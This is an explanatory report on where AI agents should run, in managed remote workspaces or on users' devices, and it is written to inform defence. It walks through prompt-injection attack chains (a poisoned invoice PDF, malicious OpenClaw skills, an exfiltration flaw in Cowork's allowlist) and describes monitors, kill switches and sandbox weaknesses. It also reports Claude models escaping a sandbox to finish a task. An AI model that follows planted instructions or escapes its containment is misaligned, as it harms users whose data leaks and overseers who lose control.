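# Running AI agents in managed remote environments instead of on users' devices

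## The parts of an AI agent and where each can run

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running commands or sending messages. People run agents on laptops, on company servers and inside online services. Some security architects and governance researchers argue that agents should run only in managed remote workspaces, which are computing environments that an employer or provider administers away from the user's device. The laptop or phone would then serve as a screen and keyboard, like the older thin client, a simple device that displays programs running on a central server. Supporters expect this to make agents easier to watch, limit and stop. Opponents would leave agents on people's own devices, or put the controls on the models and the services that agents use. Who imposes the arrangement also matters, because an employer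 setting policy for its staff has powers that a government making a rule for a whole society may lack.

An AI agent has several parts, and they don't all have to run on the same machine.

### One task, five parts

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to find the invoices in the week's email and enter the amounts in a spreadsheet. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, works, and an email agent works in much the same way. An ordinary program adds standing instructions and a list of available tools to the bookkeeper's request and sends the whole text to a language model. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the unread messages. The program carries out the call, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.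 One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Five things are at work here:

- Inference is the running of the trained model to produce output.
- The agent loop is the ordinary program that calls the model, carries out the actions it requests and feeds back the results.
- Tool execution is the opening of messages and the writing of cells, along with any code the agent runs on the way.
- Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that let the program into the mailbox and the spreadsheet.
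- Data means the emails and the spreadsheet, and also the record of the session, which soon holds copies of a good part of both.

The usual diagram of an agent loop shows none of these locations. NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture*, a design for company-run agent workspaces, is meant to fill that gap. The loop can run separately from the model. *Nexus* (2026) moved a complete agent loop between a device running OpenWrt, a version of Linux for routers, and a container in the cloud, while inference stayed remote. The same program worked in both places. The test was small, with four pairs of runs for each of two input sizes, but it suggests that the loop needs little computing power. In the cloud runs with the smaller input, a task lasted about 24 seconds, and the agent used about 0.135 seconds of processor time and 80 megabytes of memory. A cheap laptop can easily handle that, because the heavy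 computation happens wherever the model runs.

Data is the hardest of the five parts to keep in one place. Codex CLI resends the conversation so far with every call to the model, including the results of earlier tool calls. If the bookkeeper's agent works this way, it sends the text of each invoice it opens to the machine that runs the model, and sends it again with every later call. Most of the spreadsheet's contents may also leave the laptop this way, even if the file itself stays there.

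### Four configurations

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into four deployment configurations to work out where an AI system operating beyond human control would leave traces that outsiders might detect. The same configurations are equally useful for describing where an agent's parts run. The table shows where each part typically runs in each configuration, though the paper stresses that the four can overlap.

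| Configuration | Inference | Agent loop and tool execution | Credentials and data | Current product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted enterprise | Usually a model provider's servers | The organisation's own servers or rented cloud | The same environment | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime |
| Embedded in a vendor's online service | Servers under the vendor's control | The vendor's product | The vendor's product, as far as the client grants access | claude.ai |
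| Hybrid | A model provider's servers | The user's machine | The user's machine, with text going to the provider | Claude Code |
| Fully local | The user's machine | The user's machine | The user's machine | OpenClaw with a local model |

The organisation that uses a cloud-hosted enterprise agent owns it, sets its access rules and keeps its logs, but commonly rents the model through a commercial interface. Amazon's AgentCore Runtime hosts such agents. It runs each user session in its own small virtual machine and lets the customer choose among models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others. Of the four configurations, the cloud-hosted enterprise agent is the closest to a managed remote workspace.

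With an embedded agent, the vendor makes most of those choices. The client did not build the agent, can adjust it only as far as the vendor permits, and may share the underlying infrastructure with hundreds of other clients. Anthropic's claude.ai, for example, began as a chat service and now also runs code. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this code runs in a temporary container on the company's own infrastructure. Nothing runs on the user's machine, and the agent cannot reach the user's files, so the bookkeeper would have to upload the spreadsheet or connect an online account. The line between this configuration and the enterprise one can blur, because a company's own cloud agent can appear inside a vendor's office software. Microsoft's Azure Foundry provides a separate virtual machine for each session of an agent, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the service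 also supports agent runs across Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Bollinger and colleagues' example of a hybrid is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It runs in a terminal on the user's computer, with access to local files and development tools, and sends all its inference to Anthropic.

Fully local agents use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. OpenClaw, the best-known agent that people run at home, can work this way but often doesn't. It is an open-source personal assistant, first released in November 2025, that people install on their own machines and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Slack. Its developers suggest it for tasks including checking inboxes, coordinating calendars and running coding agents. Its central program, the Gateway, holds the credentials and settings and passes requests between the messaging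 apps, the tools and a model.

That model can run on the same computer. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* explains how to run OpenClaw with Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. OpenClaw can also download and set up a local model itself, but OpenClaw's *Local models* warns that such models lack the safety filters that hosted providers apply.

Many agents that people call local are hybrid. OpenClaw's developers call it "local-first", yet United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes its Gateway as sitting between the user's apps and tools and an external language model. Bolin calls Codex CLI a local software agent, and it runs on the user's machine, but it sends a request to a web address for each inference step. The user can change that address to any compatible server, so in principle the agent can be made fully local by changing one line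 in a settings file to point to a server on the same machine. The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed about infrastructure broadly agreed that hybrid agents are the norm, with a local machine carrying out the actions and a model in the cloud doing the reasoning.

The label "cloud" is no more reliable. *AgBench* (Han and Saikumar, 2026) compares "local-only" and "cloud-only" agents on personal computers, but only the model's location differs, and the tools run on the user's device in both cases. OpenClaw's optional cloud workers are close to the reverse. *The trust boundary*, from OpenClaw, describes how they carry out a session's coding work on a disposable remote machine with credentials that expire after ten minutes, while the Gateway keeps the lasting record and relays the calls to the model.

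For most agents in use, inference probably already runs somewhere other than the laptop. A rule requiring remote execution would therefore mainly move the loop and the tools, along with the credentials and data they need. NVIDIA describes the same division when it writes that "the endpoint attaches, but the workspace executes". An endpoint is a device that a person uses directly. In that design, the model is a separate service that may run near the workspace or elsewhere.

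### Prompt injection and the boundaries against it

One of the bookkeeper's emails might contain a genuine invoice followed by an instruction for the agent to send the client list to an outside address. The loop puts the email into the same text as the bookkeeper's request, and the model may follow the planted instruction. In this attack, called prompt injection, instructions hidden in material an agent reads divert it from what its user wants.

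Developers train models to resist planted instructions, with a good deal of success. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses. An attacker who can email an agent can easily send it a hundred messages. Planted instructions can also arrive through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. It had little basis for treating the instructions as an attack, because they came from its user.

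Engineers therefore also put limits around the agent that apply whatever the model outputs. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code inside can reach. The one Anthropic added to Claude Code lets commands read files, restricts writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. Sandboxes differ in how much of the agent they enclose. According to Anthropic's guide to sandboxing, this one covers only shell commands, so Claude Code's file tools and its connectors to other software still run directly on the host computer. The guide's other methods enclose the whole program, one of them directly on the host's operating system and the rest in a container or a virtual machine. OpenClaw leaves sandboxing off by default and runs commands on the host without requiring approval, which its developers defend as a deliberate choice for an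 assistant with one trusted operator.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor keeps it separate from other virtual machines on the same hardware. A virtual machine provides stronger isolation than a container, because containers normally share the core of the host's operating system. Virtual machines are common in data centres, but a laptop can run one too, so strong isolation does not require a remote machine. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, executes code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop, where it can see only the folders on the disk that the user has selected. Anthropic originally ran the agent loop in the virtual machine too. Because the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Anthropic later moved the loop out but kept code execution inside.

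Egress control limits which outside addresses an environment may contact. NVIDIA's workspace blocks every destination that is not on an approved list, and neither the agent nor its user can add to the list during a session. Such a rule would stop the bookkeeper's agent from uploading the client list to an unknown server. It would not stop the agent from emailing the client list to a stranger if the agent has permission to send email. Anthropic's sandboxing guide warns that any network access can leak data the agent can read.

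Credentials can be kept outside the environment where the agent's code runs. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the first design of the company's hosted agent service ran the model's code in the same container as the user's access tokens. An attacker who injected an instruction only had to get the model to read its environment to obtain the tokens, and could then have started new sessions without the original restrictions. The engineers moved the tokens out of the sandbox. For many tools, a go-between program now fetches the right token from a secure store and calls the outside service. With this design, the bookkeeper's agent could still misuse the mailbox during the session, but it could not reveal the mailbox's access token.

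### Monitoring, intervention and containment

People who want better control over agents may mean monitoring, intervention or containment. Monitoring means seeing what an agent does, either as it happens or from records afterwards. Intervention means being able to pause, redirect or stop it. Containment means limiting what it can reach or change, whatever it attempts.

An overseer can have logs, a stop button or an egress rule without the other two. Suppose the planted sentence works and the bookkeeper's agent starts sending the client list to a stranger. An employer with only complete logs can reconstruct the episode the next morning, after the list has gone. Anthropic's hosted service keeps such a log, recording every model call, tool call and result, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*. NVIDIA's design lets an administrator cut off a session within seconds, but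 a stop button alone helps only if somebody knows there is a reason to use it. A strict egress rule could block the transfer with nobody watching, though perhaps nobody would ever learn that the agent had tried.

Users who can block an agent's actions may not review them carefully. Claude Code originally asked the user's permission before each risky step, which let the user see the action and block it. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

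Containment can interfere with monitoring. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches a machine for suspicious activity and can block it. When corporate security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why their EDR could not monitor the agent. The virtual machine used to contain the agent also prevented the EDR from observing it. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledged that this is not the same as live monitoring.

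## The case for running agents only in managed remote workspaces

An employer that administers the virtual machine an agent runs in can install its EDR software there, which removes the blind spot that security teams found in Claude Cowork. The most detailed case for this approach is NVIDIA's *Secure Agent Workspace Reference Design*, a blueprint for other companies to build from, last updated in June 2026. Its opening chapter, *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory*, describes the user's device as "a presentation layer, not an execution layer".

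The requirement to run agents in managed remote workspaces doesn't extend to all programming. NVIDIA's *Where Secure Agent Workspace Fits* leaves everyday programming on the laptop, where it is faster and works offline, as long as no agent is acting autonomously. Agents that work unattended belong in the workspace, and NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* lists them as "explicitly not approved on the local laptop".

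### NVIDIA's design, step by step

Each employee gets a separate virtual machine. An agent writes and runs code on its host even for tasks that sound clerical, such as summarising email, so NVIDIA's *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not* rejects containers as the main barrier and makes the virtual machine a precondition for the other controls. The virtual machine also keeps running when the employee's laptop is shut, so an agent can work on one task for days.

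At NVIDIA, the employee can log in only through an access broker, a service that checks the company's single sign-on system and opens a short session. The broker records who connected, when, from where and for how long. The agent's traffic to the company's internal systems goes through the same broker, so an administrator who revokes the employee's sign-on access also cuts the agent off from those systems.

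The firewall that blocks unapproved internet addresses is a response to what security engineers call the "lethal trifecta". A data thief can exploit an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted material and can send information out. NVIDIA offers two kinds of workspace, each removing one of these conditions. Corporate workspaces can reach internal systems but only approved outside addresses, while public workspaces have wide internet access but cannot reach the company's network. NVIDIA concedes that this only makes data theft harder, and that an agent could still destroy records, overload internal systems or get its facts wrong.

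A credential proxy keeps passwords and keys away from the agent, much like the go-between in Anthropic's hosted service.

The security team also writes a policy on which files the agent may read, which commands it may run and which services it may contact. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a central system that signs this policy cryptographically and sends it to each workspace, where software confirms before every action that the rules are in force. NVIDIA's sandbox for enforcing these rules is called OpenShell. Each piece of work also needs a signed delegation record. According to NVIDIA's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?*, this record sets out the task, the tools and resources, the time limit and whether a human must approve changes. The employee responsible for the agent can withdraw the record.

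Agents can read, search, summarise and draft on their own, but under NVIDIA's *Operating Properties* a human must approve any action that changes, deletes, sends or publishes something. For example, a coding agent works in its own copy of the code and proposes a change for somebody to merge. NVIDIA's *Agent Blueprint Patterns* states that "a prompt is not a security boundary" and treats human review as the last line of defence because approved changes are often hard to reverse. Approval also makes a particular person accountable for the change.

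It is unclear how much review this would involve. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* also requires review whenever an agent handles untrusted data. Taken literally, that covers almost every email from outside the company, so the bookkeeper would spend much of the day approving requests. If the bookkeeper responds to repeated requests as Claude Code's users do, they would be paying little attention by the hundredth.

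The workspace sends its logs to the company's central security system. Some events come from the sandbox inside the virtual machine and others from the platform outside it, so an attacker who takes over the machine can't block all of them. An administrator who sees something wrong can use a kill switch to stop the virtual machine and end the session, then rebuild the machine from a clean image.

### Which controls survive an attack

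NVIDIA introduces these controls in two phases. Phase I, which NVIDIA says customers can deploy today, puts controls around the virtual machine, including sign-on, the broker, the approved list, human review and logging. Phase II adds the sandbox, the credential proxy and the signed policies. For both phases, NVIDIA assumes that the company already patches and monitors its virtual machines.

The table condenses NVIDIA's account of what remains when an attacker gains control at different levels.

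| What the attacker controls | What remains in Phase I | What Phase II adds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, for example through prompt injection | Approved list at the network boundary; human review of changes; logs | A sandbox that blocks by default; the credential proxy; a policy check on every call |
| Ordinary code running inside the agent's process | Limits on the workspace's processes; approved list | Tighter limits on processes and system calls; secrets stay in the proxy |
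| The virtual machine's whole operating system | Detection of unusual traffic; kill switch; clean rebuild; withdrawal of the employee's sign-on; comparison of logs across workspaces | Protection of the policy against tampering; secrets, if the proxy is outside the machine; logs from outside the machine |
| The hypervisor or the system that manages it | Nothing in the design; the infrastructure provider must respond | The same |

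The case for the workspace is strongest when an attacker controls the whole operating system. On a laptop, that attacker can reach the employee's files, browser sessions and saved passwords, and can tamper with any security software on the same machine. In a workspace, an administrator can still switch the machine off from outside, and commands run inside the machine can't reconfigure the firewall outside it.

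However, Phase II protects secrets from an attacker with full control of the virtual machine only if the company runs the credential proxy outside that machine, an arrangement that NVIDIA associates with regulated industries. A company that stops at Phase I has no credential proxy. NVIDIA also suggests confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect a workspace from its host, but only as an optional extra. These claims describe a design and don't show how often its boundaries would fail in use.

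### Microsoft's advice on OpenClaw

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers advised companies to treat the AI agent OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and called it unsuitable for a standard personal or work computer. OpenClaw reads text from strangers, downloads add-on skills that can contain code, and acts through the accounts its user has connected. The researchers warned that an attacker could steal credentials and data, change the agent's memory so that it keeps following the attacker's instructions, or take over the computer by getting the agent to run malicious code.

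A plausible attack through OpenClaw has five steps. An attacker publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. A developer installs it, or the agent does so without asking. The skill reads the agent's stored tokens and settings. The attacker then uses those tokens through ordinary interfaces, where the activity looks like legitimate automation. Finally, the attacker adds a scheduled task or a new permission to keep access without any conventional malware.

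*Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, cites the security firm Koi's count of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub by mid-February. It also reports that a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw by late April, including over 100 of high severity. OpenClaw's developers have since fixed many of these vulnerabilities.

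Microsoft thought that most organisations might be right not to deploy OpenClaw at all. It advised those that wanted to test it to use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer, with accounts created for the purpose and no sensitive data, and to expect to rebuild the machine regularly. A spare laptop would be enough for this.

### Products and official guidance

Microsoft and Amazon both sell managed desktops for agents. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) describes pools of cloud PCs, which are Windows machines running in Microsoft's data centres. An agent checks one out for a task and returns it afterwards. The agent has its own identity, so the logs separate its actions from a person's, and a user can take control at any point, for example to enter a password. The service became generally available in June 2026, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft Windows 365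 for Agents*. Licensing School's *GA of Windows 365 for Agents* gives an on-demand price of $0.40 an hour, or $3.20 for an eight-hour day, before other licences.

Amazon's version lets an operator watch an agent live and revoke its access during a session, according to AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents* (2026). Unlike in NVIDIA's design, the agent itself can run anywhere and connect to the managed desktop (AWS, *Amazon WorkSpaces now lets AI agents operate desktop applications (Preview)*, 2026). A company could therefore keep the agent loop on a laptop and use Amazon only for the desktop. The operator could then see and stop what the agent did on that desktop, but not what it did on the laptop.

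All of these companies sell something that their advice supports. NVIDIA names its own sandbox and workstations in its design, and suggests its networking chips as an option. Microsoft's OpenClaw post matches each precaution to Microsoft security products, such as Defender and Purview, and the company also rents out the cloud PCs. Amazon rents out the desktops. Microsoft also has a reason to support local agents, because it sells Windows for laptops. Neowin's *Microsoft announces a new version of Windows 365 Cloud PCs* reports that developers can choose to run their agents locally or in the cloud.

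Governments have less to sell, and they repeat parts of this advice. IMDA, which drew on the experience of Microsoft and Tencent among others, tells users to keep OpenClaw off their main devices and run it on "a dedicated device or a separate cloud instance". It also recommends putting the kill switch, network rules and logging in a separate layer that the agent cannot change. CGTN (2026) reports that in March 2026 two Chinese cybersecurity bodies told ordinary users to install OpenClaw on dedicated devices, virtual machines or containers, and to avoid everyday work computers.

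The Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, in May 2026. It recommends running agents in isolated environments where they cannot alter the logs, requiring human approval for high-impact actions and, for now, using agents only for low-risk tasks. It does not specify whether the isolated environments should be remote or on users' devices.

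The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further in interim advice that August, telling organisations to always run agents in a sandbox. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes its four-level scale for network restrictions, which ranges from unrestricted access at the lowest level to no outside network at the highest, with the model running locally. Dedicated hardware is the highest level on a similar scale for computing. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also advised separating the agent's execution from inference where possible.

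The agencies broadly agree with NVIDIA on isolation, logging and human approval, and several also want network access blocked and a reliable way to stop the agent. But their advice on isolation doesn't require a remote workspace, since a company could follow it by running the agent on a second computer in the same office.

### Whether the workspace has to be far away

NVIDIA's design allows managed workspaces to run outside a data centre. Its *Deployment Tiers* lists five sizes of installation, from a basic virtual machine to a company-wide fleet. One is a powerful workstation beside the user's desk, which NVIDIA recommends for researchers, sensitive material and agents that use a local model. NVIDIA describes the pattern as the same across all five. It also plans to offer OpenShell on ordinary operating systems such as Windows and Ubuntu, so the controls inside the workspace don't depend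 on a data centre either.

This suggests that who administers the machine matters more than where it is. Most of the protection comes from keeping the employee's own files and logged-in accounts out of the workspace, and from preventing both the employee and the agent from changing its rules. Keeping the machine elsewhere probably helps too, since an employee can tamper with or unplug a machine under the desk, and a data centre is easier to keep running overnight. Those benefits are smaller, though, and someone who wants only the larger ones could accept a well-managed local machine.

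### A poisoned invoice on a laptop and in a workspace

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent receives a supplier's invoice as a PDF with instructions hidden in white text on the last page, and the model follows them. The first instruction is to run a short script that collects saved passwords and uploads them to an outside server. The next are to email the client list to a stranger and to save a note in the agent's memory so that it does the same every Friday.

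On the laptop, the agent is OpenClaw with its default settings. Nothing stops it from reading the PDF, and the only record may be a log in a temporary folder that, as IMDA points out, the computer clears when it restarts. The script runs with the bookkeeper's permissions, so it can read any file the bookkeeper can open, including the tokens OpenClaw stores. The employer's EDR software might record or block the script, but agents run scripts all day. The upload goes through unless the company's firewall blocks the address. The email leaves from the bookkeeper's own account and looks like any other. The note in the agent's memory survives a restart.

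If someone notices the next morning, the employer can disconnect the laptop and cancel every password and token the script could have read, perhaps including the bookkeeper's personal ones. But the employer can't get the client list back.

In a Phase I workspace, the agent still reads the PDF and may still run the script. The script can't reach the files on the bookkeeper's laptop, but it may find credentials inside the workspace, because the credential proxy isn't added until Phase II. The firewall blocks the upload and records the attempt, which gives the security team its first warning. The email is held as a draft until the bookkeeper reviews it. The bookkeeper may notice that it would send a client list to a stranger and refuse, or may click "approve" without looking.

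Phase II makes the middle of the attack harder. The sandbox blocks the script unless the policy allows it, the passwords are behind the proxy, and the log records both the attempted command and the network traffic. An administrator can stop the virtual machine and withdraw the delegation record without touching the bookkeeper's laptop.

The note in memory is what the workspace handles least well. A workspace keeps its files for days or weeks, so the note may still be there on Friday. NVIDIA's periodic rebuild clears changes to the operating system, but a company would want to restore what its agent had learned, and could restore the note with it. In its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore tells organisations to include the agent's memory in their recovery from an attack.

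The laptop in this example is badly set up. An employer could narrow the gap by giving it a strict firewall and requiring approval for emails, but the bookkeeper's other files and accounts would still be on the same machine as the agent.

### The premises of the argument

The case for the workspace rests on four premises:

1. The overseer sees the acts that matter.
2. The boundary around the workspace holds.
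3. A stop comes in time.
4. Little agent work goes elsewhere.

If these assumptions are true, agents are much easier to watch, limit and stop when they run only in managed remote workspaces. None of the assumptions has to be perfectly true, because the controls partly make up for one another. A stop that takes ten minutes is fast enough if the dangerous email is still waiting for approval. A careless approval does less damage if the delegation record gave the agent access to only one client's file.

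In Phase I, the overseer sees recordings of sessions and of traffic at the edge of the workspace, plus some of what happens inside from the EDR software. Only Phase II checks and records individual tool calls. Even an overseer who sees every action may not recognise the harmful one. For example, the poisoned invoice results in an email with an attachment, which bookkeepers send routinely.

Advocates can point to long experience with the isolation boundary. NVIDIA notes that IT departments already run production systems in virtual machines with this degree of isolation. However, those systems did not usually try to escape their virtual machines, and the NCSC warned that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in their own sandboxes. It issued its advice after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models.

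The kill switch works quickly, but somebody has to use it. One of the main attractions of NVIDIA's design is that agents can keep working while their users sleep, yet IMDA advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods. The NCSC suggests that organisations first run experiments in office hours and move to nights and weekends once the controls have worked. Requiring approval before each important action also helps, because the action waits for a person even if nobody is watching the agent.

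The premise about work going elsewhere differs from the others because nothing inside the workspace can compensate if it is wrong. If the bookkeeper finds the approvals tiresome and installs OpenClaw at home, the workspace's firewall and kill switch have no effect on that agent.

### An employer's policy and a rule for society

An employer can do a lot to make the premises true, because it owns the laptops, issues the accounts and controls the network. It can block connections to the accounting system from anywhere except the workspace, which limits what an unapproved agent can reach. It also only needs to protect its own data and systems, and it can mostly assume that staff are on its side. NVIDIA relies on that assumption when it gives each agent a subset of its user's permissions. The design protects the company from an agent that goes wrong or is tricked, but much less from an employee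 who has enough permissions to do harm and personally approves the agent's actions.

A rule for a whole society would have to cover everyone, including freelancers, people at home and companies that would rather not comply. Someone would have to run workspaces for these groups, and someone would have to decide what counted as misuse. The rule would also have a wider aim, because the public has an interest in stopping agents that harm third parties on their users' instructions. Users who want agents for fraud have a strong reason to avoid managed workspaces, so the agents that most need watching are the most likely to run outside them.

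Monitoring by an employer does not automatically make an agent's activity visible to the public. When a company runs an agent in the cloud, Bollinger and colleagues explain, the model provider logs the calls to the model and the company logs the use of tools. To an outside observer working from public information, the arrangement is "almost entirely opaque". Their main exception is shadow AI, the tools that staff use without approval, which can expose data outside the company's controlled systems. If every employer followed NVIDIA's design, agents might therefore be well supervised while the public still knew little about what they were doing, unless the law gave someone access to the logs.

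## The case for leaving agents on users' own devices

A bookkeeper might use email, scanned receipts in a folder on a laptop, an old accounting program installed only on that laptop, and a browser logged in to the bank. An agent on the laptop can use all of these. An agent in a managed workspace needs copies of the files, a new installation of the program and a fresh login, and somebody has to arrange that for each employee.

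People who favor leaving agents on users' devices make the practical argument that agents are more useful close to people's files and tools, and that engineers can contain them there. They also make a political argument about who controls software that reads people's messages and acts in their names. An IT department may well accept the practical argument without being interested in the political one.

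### What an agent can reach from the device

The practical case is that a coding agent has "limited usefulness" without access to the user's files, command line and network, as Anthropic's engineers write in a May 2026 account of how the company contains Claude. They contrast such an agent with claude.ai, which is separated from the user's computer and is therefore limited in both the harm it can do and its usefulness.

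Even agents that run remotely often depend on the user's device. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has run new tasks on Anthropic's servers by default since July 2026. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that these tasks can use local files, locally installed tools or the user's browser only while the desktop app is open and connected. If a bookkeeper shuts a laptop that holds receipts the task needs, the task continues but can't open them.

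Cost and speed are also reasons to run agents locally. *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Microsoft plans to have its Copilot assistant gather a user's tax documents from around a laptop without contacting the cloud, which the company expects to be cheaper and faster. This depends on a model small enough to run on the laptop, but moving the files to a data centre first would be a nuisance.

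### From permission prompts to sandboxes

An agent with this much access needs limits, and Anthropic at first relied on users to set them through permission prompts in Claude Code. Users approved about 93% of those prompts. Anthropic then put a sandbox around the agent's commands and stopped asking about most of what happened inside it. The sandbox runs on the user's own machine, using isolation features already in macOS and Linux, and it cut the number of prompts by 84%. Anthropic gives no figure for whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

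The sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a hijacked agent with open network access could send out any secret keys it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code watched the general course of its work and stepped in when it went wrong. They let it act without approval about twice as often as new users did, but also interrupted it more often. Supervising this way requires someone who can recognise trouble in a stream of commands, and Anthropic expects it to get harder as the commands grow more ambitious and people run several agents at once.

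A second model can do some of the supervising. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to check commands before they run. It stops about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Because the other 17% get through, Anthropic recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox rather than as a replacement for one.

Cowork's users are less likely to understand commands. A bookkeeper, for example, can't be expected to know whether a line of code deletes temporary files or the year's accounts. Anthropic therefore gave Cowork a stronger boundary, a virtual machine on the user's desktop, which doesn't depend on the user's judgement. Users can make a shared folder read-only or prevent deletions, and a company's administrators can limit which folders staff may share.

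Claude Code has a program outside the sandbox that decides, for each command, whether the sandbox applies. A persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's approval can lead it to run a command without protection. Cowork's first version ran the agent loop inside the virtual machine, and no program outside the machine could grant exceptions. Strong local isolation therefore takes away some of the user's freedom to make exceptions, much as a managed workspace does.

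### Why Anthropic puts limits on the environment first

Anthropic draws its main lesson from an internal phishing exercise in which Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have followed it too. A network rule that blocked the upload, together with a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach, would have prevented the leak.

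Anthropic concludes from this and similar incidents that developers should contain the environment first and steer the model second. Training and filters only influence an agent's behavior, while a boundary limits the actions available to it. The boundary also works even if nobody knows whether the danger comes from a careless user, an outside attacker or the model itself. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task, so more capable models still need a boundary.

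This argument supports isolation but gives only limited support to remote execution, because an employer can also block an upload and hide a credentials file on a laptop. The remote workspace still has the advantage of starting without the employee's personal credentials, whereas many coding tools on a laptop can read most of the disk by default. Cowork's designers tried to get the same advantage locally by sharing only the folders a user selects.

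Local tools can also be easier to check. Anthropic points out that a user can read the code of a locally installed tool and keep it at a fixed version, whereas a remote tool's operator can change it after the user has approved it. Anthropic has also published the code for Claude Code's sandbox. The software developer Willison (2026), who had often complained that poor documentation makes it hard to know how far to trust a sandbox, praised the company's account of its containment methods. Outside experts can review this material, even though most bookkeepers will never read it.

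### Agent isolation in Windows

In June 2026, Microsoft announced that it was building isolation for agents into Windows, and introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) as an early preview (*Windows platform security for AI agents*, 2026). By October, the containers were generally available on Windows 11, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026).

A developer or administrator lists the files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list while the agent runs. The agent can't add to the list because, as *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026) puts it, "an agent cannot be its own security authority". In its example, a coding agent updating a website needs to read the live server's settings to understand how the site works, but it might decide that changing them is the quickest way to finish. MXC is meant to block that change.

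The June announcement described two forms of isolation for early release:

- Process isolation puts a light boundary around code the agent runs in the user's own environment. Microsoft recommends it for coding agents, which need to respond quickly.
- Session isolation gives the agent a separate Windows account, away from the user's desktop and clipboard. Windows records what the agent does under that account, so an investigator can tell its actions from the user's.

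Microsoft also plans to use small virtual machines for riskier work, because research shows that models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. It intends to apply the same rules to its cloud PCs. A company could then write one policy and choose a laptop or a data centre for each task, so the choice of location would be less fundamental than either side tends to suggest.

In February, Microsoft's security researchers called OpenClaw unsuitable for a standard personal or work computer. In June, Microsoft announced that OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, "runs securely" on Windows with MXC, as does the companion program that carries out actions on a device. MXC's limits on file and network access address the February warning that malicious code could take over the computer. They do much less about the warning that OpenClaw acts through its user's connected accounts, such as email.

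NVIDIA's workspace design rules out unattended agents on laptops, but its OpenShell sandbox now runs on Windows using MXC. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicting that MXC will "revolutionize how agents are built and deployed". Huang was speaking at the launch of a $2,599 Microsoft laptop with an NVIDIA chip, and NVIDIA can sell hardware whether agents run on users' devices or remotely.

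In October, employers still lacked central management for MXC. Millward reports that Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, was due to control MXC's process containers "soon". Isolation is harder to ensure outside work. Windows can make it available to millions of people who have no IT department, but somebody still has to choose to use it, and a developer who wants an agent to have unrestricted access to a home computer can leave MXC out.

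### Where the local boundaries failed

By Anthropic's own account, outsiders reported three similar flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. In each case, the program acted on material from a downloaded project before the user had agreed to trust that project. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the program wait for that agreement.

Another failure involved Cowork's list of approved internet addresses. The filter checked where data was going but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic's own service had to be on the list for Cowork to work, so a planted instruction could send files to an attacker's account on that service. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) described what appears to be the same flaw in January, soon after Cowork's release. Anthropic added a check that accepts only the session's own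 credentials. It now thinks of an approved address as permission to use everything the service at that address can do.

Moving the agent to a data centre would not have prevented this leak. NVIDIA's workspace also relies on a list of approved addresses, and any company is likely to approve some service where outsiders can hold accounts. The main difference is that a workspace set up for one task may hold less to steal than a folder on somebody's laptop, though this depends on how carefully the company sets it up.

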